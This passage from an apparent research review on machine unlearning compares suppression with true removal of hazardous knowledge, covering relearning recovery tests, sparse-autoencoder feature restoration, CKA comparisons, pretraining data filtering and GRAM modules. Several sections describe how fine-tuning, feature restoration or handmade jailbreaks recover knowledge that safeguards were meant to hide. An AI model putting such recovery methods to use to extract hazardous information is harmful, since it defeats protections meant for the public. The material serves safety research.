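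The results differed for the fourth kind of fact, birthdays the model had learned in an ordinary round of fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same training, so the test found little remaining knowledge after unlearning with those two methods.

This exception matters for TOFU, which also adds its facts through a short round of fine-tuning. A method that removes the facts about TOFU's fictional authors may still only suppress knowledge learned in the main training. However, Deeb and Roger saw the difference on only one set of invented facts, and with 157 questions in each test group and two runs, their accuracies are uncertain by up to 5.5 points.

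The 88% figure also applies only to the 2024 methods. A similar attack recovered less knowledge from models unlearned with CIR and RepSelect, which came later.

### A model that understands French but does not write it

Testing a single ability can mislead even when an edit works as intended. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, the edit that stopped Gemma 3 from writing French left its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance intact.

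A French writing test would have shown complete forgetting, while a comprehension test would have shown none. The model can evidently still use its knowledge of French while the edit is active.

French may be an unusually easy case, because choosing the language of a reply could well be a separate step from understanding the question. Knowledge of a hazardous fact may be harder to separate from the ability to state it. But the experiment does show that losing an output does not prove that an SAE edit has removed the knowledge behind it.

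### Putting features back into image models

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain without the forget set, so researchers can compare unlearned classifiers with retrained ones.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 12 methods for making a vision transformer forget one class of images, such as birds. They took a model pretrained on a very large image collection and fine-tuned it on ten classes. They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to identify 20 features specific to birds. Switching these features off in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on other classes by less than a quarter of a point.

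They then showed the same image to the original and the unlearned model and changed each of the selected features in the unlearned one. If $f_{\text{orig}}$ and $f_{\text{unl}}$ are the feature's strengths in the two models, the new strength is

$$\hat f = f_{\text{unl}} + 10\,(f_{\text{orig}} - f_{\text{unl}}) .$$

Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had suppressed the forgotten class rather than deleted it if the model recognised the class again after features were restored. Restoring features at layer 10 brought accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% for eight of the 12 methods, both for birds and for gas pumps in a second dataset. For example, training on random labels had lowered accuracy on birds to zero, and restoring features raised it to 100%.

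The formula makes this conclusion less secure. If a feature has strength 4 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one, its new strength is $1 + 10 \times 3 = 31$, nearly eight times the original value. If the unlearned model has kept the feature at 4, its strength stays at 4. The intervention is therefore strongest where unlearning has weakened the features most. High restored accuracy shows that later layers still respond to a strong bird signal, but it is weaker evidence that the signal survived in the unlearned model's own activations.

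One of the 12 methods supports this doubt. Jang and colleagues retrained the pretrained model on the nine classes other than birds. It recognised no birds, but its accuracy on them rose to 99.4% after the restoration. They attribute this to general visual features that the model kept from pretraining. If so, retraining from a pretrained model is not a clean reference, because the model may already have learned about the class. Either way, the test gives the same result for an unlearned model and for one that never saw the class during fine-tuning.

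EU-K, a method that resets some layers, was the only one to stay at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion. But if the reset layers come after the restored features, they may be unable to use those features. The published results also cover only the forgotten class, so they do not show how much each method damaged the rest of the model.

### Ten retrained models as a reference

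For a cleaner reference, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026, *Erased, but Not Gone*) trained ten image classifiers from scratch without the forget class, each with a different random seed. They held out another retrained model as a positive control, which any good measure of forgetting should accept.

They compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA computes how similar the activations are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two resulting patterns agree. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same up to scale. Rotating the activations does not affect the score. The table shows some results for ResNet-18, a small network, on the CIFAR-10 image set.

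| Model | Accuracy on the forget class | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models, forget images | CKA with retrained models, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Held-out retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 |

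All four unlearning methods look about as good as retraining when judged by accuracy alone. But SCRUB and Amnesiac made the activations on forget-class images less similar to those of the retrained models. SSD closed about 10% of the gap between the original and the held-out model, and POUR-P, whose design takes representations into account, closed about 21%.

The control also shows that a very low score on a common privacy measure can be a trace of the editing, although researchers usually treat lower scores as better. The measure is the success rate of attempts to infer whether an image was in the training data. The held-out model, which never saw the images, scored 26.3%, whereas Amnesiac scored 4.2% and SSD 4.9%.

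The average shift in activations also shows collateral damage. On forget images, SCRUB's shift had a cosine similarity of 0.925 with the shift that retraining causes. On other images the similarity was −0.280, so SCRUB moved their activations partly in the opposite direction. The held-out model reached only 0.543 on those images, so even a perfect method should not be expected to score close to 1.

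A difference from the retrained model does not prove that knowledge remains. Amnesiac's CKA of 0.087 could mean that the method badly distorted the model's activations on those images. Relearning gives more direct evidence, and Yong and colleagues report that the mismatch is associated with faster recovery of the forgotten class.

### Features that retraining would have added

Two models can give identical answers using different internal representations, then give different answers once training resumes. Suppose a retrained model represents an image with a single feature of strength 1 and multiplies it by a weight of 2, while an unlearned model has a feature of strength 2 and a weight of 1. Both outputs are 2. If a training step updates only the final weight, the change is proportional to the feature's strength. When the retrained model's weight falls by 0.1 to 1.9, the unlearned model's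 falls by 0.2 to 0.8, and their outputs become 1.9 and 1.6.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a general version of this result and show that matching a retrained model can require learning something new. In their artificial example, an easy shortcut predicts the label in all the data. A subtler pattern predicts it in the retain set but has the opposite meaning in the forget set, and the two effects cancel. A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, however small that set is, learns the subtler pattern and relies on it.

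An unlearning method that starts from the full model may never make this change. If the forget set is a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, training on random labels leaves the shortcut $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$ times as strong as the subtler pattern. For a 1% forget set, this ratio is 49.5, whereas under retraining it approaches zero. Gradient ascent can reach the right balance but may need almost as much training time as retraining from scratch.

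To look for such gaps, Dolgova and colleagues used eight methods to make a small vision transformer unlearn 20% of its training images, and compared the results with retraining. They then froze each model and trained a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The retrained model scored 90.3%, the original 89.7%, and the unlearned models between 75.5% and 89.7%. Unlearned models that lacked more of the retrained model's features generally did worse. Adding missing features and removing surplus ones usually made the models behave more like retrained ones, which makes it more likely that the features caused the difference.

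The method that reached 89.7% had almost the same feature gap as the original model, so it may have done well by changing little. Missing flower features are another form of collateral damage rather than a misuse risk, and the damage appears only when someone trains the model for a new task.

### When suppression may be enough

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can argue that it does not need to remove the knowledge. Its users can send prompts but cannot restore neurons or retrain the model, and the company can filter inputs and outputs. Deeb and Roger accept part of this argument. They grant that safety may require only that information is hard enough to reach, and that a model could in principle resist jailbreaks while still containing the knowledge.

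They object that resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure. Nobody can try every prompt, and people have extracted hazardous information from RMU models with handmade attacks after many automated attacks had failed. A test for removal is stricter than necessary but depends less on guessing what attackers will think of. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers of unlearning methods state whether they aim to remove information or make it harder to reach.

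Suppression can also fail by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made Circuit Breaking ineffective. Like RMU, this method scrambles activations on the unwanted topic. A company could therefore undo the protection by updating its model or letting customers fine-tune it.

Suppression is also harder to justify when the request concerns personal data. A person who asks for erasure wants the data gone, but a suppressed model still contains it and at best no longer outputs it. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the recovery tests above, so suppression offers little protection.

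### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

The alternative is to plan for removal before training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase. The classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the keyword list alone discards much harmless text. The classifier used less than 1% of the training compute.

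Ranking methods by forget score alone can put a less durable one first. Filtering did worse than Circuit Breaking on the forget score, multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, but it held up better when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

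Filtering caused no observed loss in abilities outside biology. Unlike suppression, however, it leaves a model able to use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. On 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer, whereas models with Circuit Breaking added did not. None of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

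Filtering also produces a single model with fixed knowledge, so a company that wants one version with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it has to train twice. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). AE Studio, a research company, developed the method with Anthropic.

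GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP in the network. The output of such a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}) ,$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The ordinary MLP always stays on. When the model trains on virology text, it uses the ordinary MLP and the virology module, and the virology module always learns. The rest of the network learns from only some of these batches, half of them in the main experiment. Virology knowledge thus collects in a part that the developer can later switch off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible configurations, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out.

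Roland and colleagues express results as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.77 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 77% of the way through its training. The table gives the ratios for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for sensitive subjects. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget.

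| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models never saw the removed topics, so they provide a baseline that most relearning tests lack. Their ratio starts at 0.78 because other stories teach the same general language, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.87 by teaching them something new. GRAM's ratios are almost identical. MaxEnt's ratio rises to 0.98, well above the level that fine-tuning could produce in a model that started without the knowledge.

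The same pattern appeared in 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM performed roughly as well as filtering, which needed five times the compute to produce five versions. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between retained and removed subjects grew with size. Each result at the two largest sizes comes from only one run.

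GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when half of the training text had no subject label. Filtering then lets unlabelled virology text into the general data, and its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Complete labels are unrealistic for a corpus of trillions of tokens, so GRAM's tolerance of missing labels may matter more than the saving in compute.

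GRAM also has a forget-retain tradeoff. In the children's stories, letting the rest of the network learn from all the sensitive text instead of none raised the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. Developers still have to balance forgetting against retention, and with GRAM they have to do so before training.

The evidence that GRAM resists recovery is also weaker than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predict text rather than what the models can do, and they do not know how instruction tuning would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and warns that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with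 general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate cleanly.
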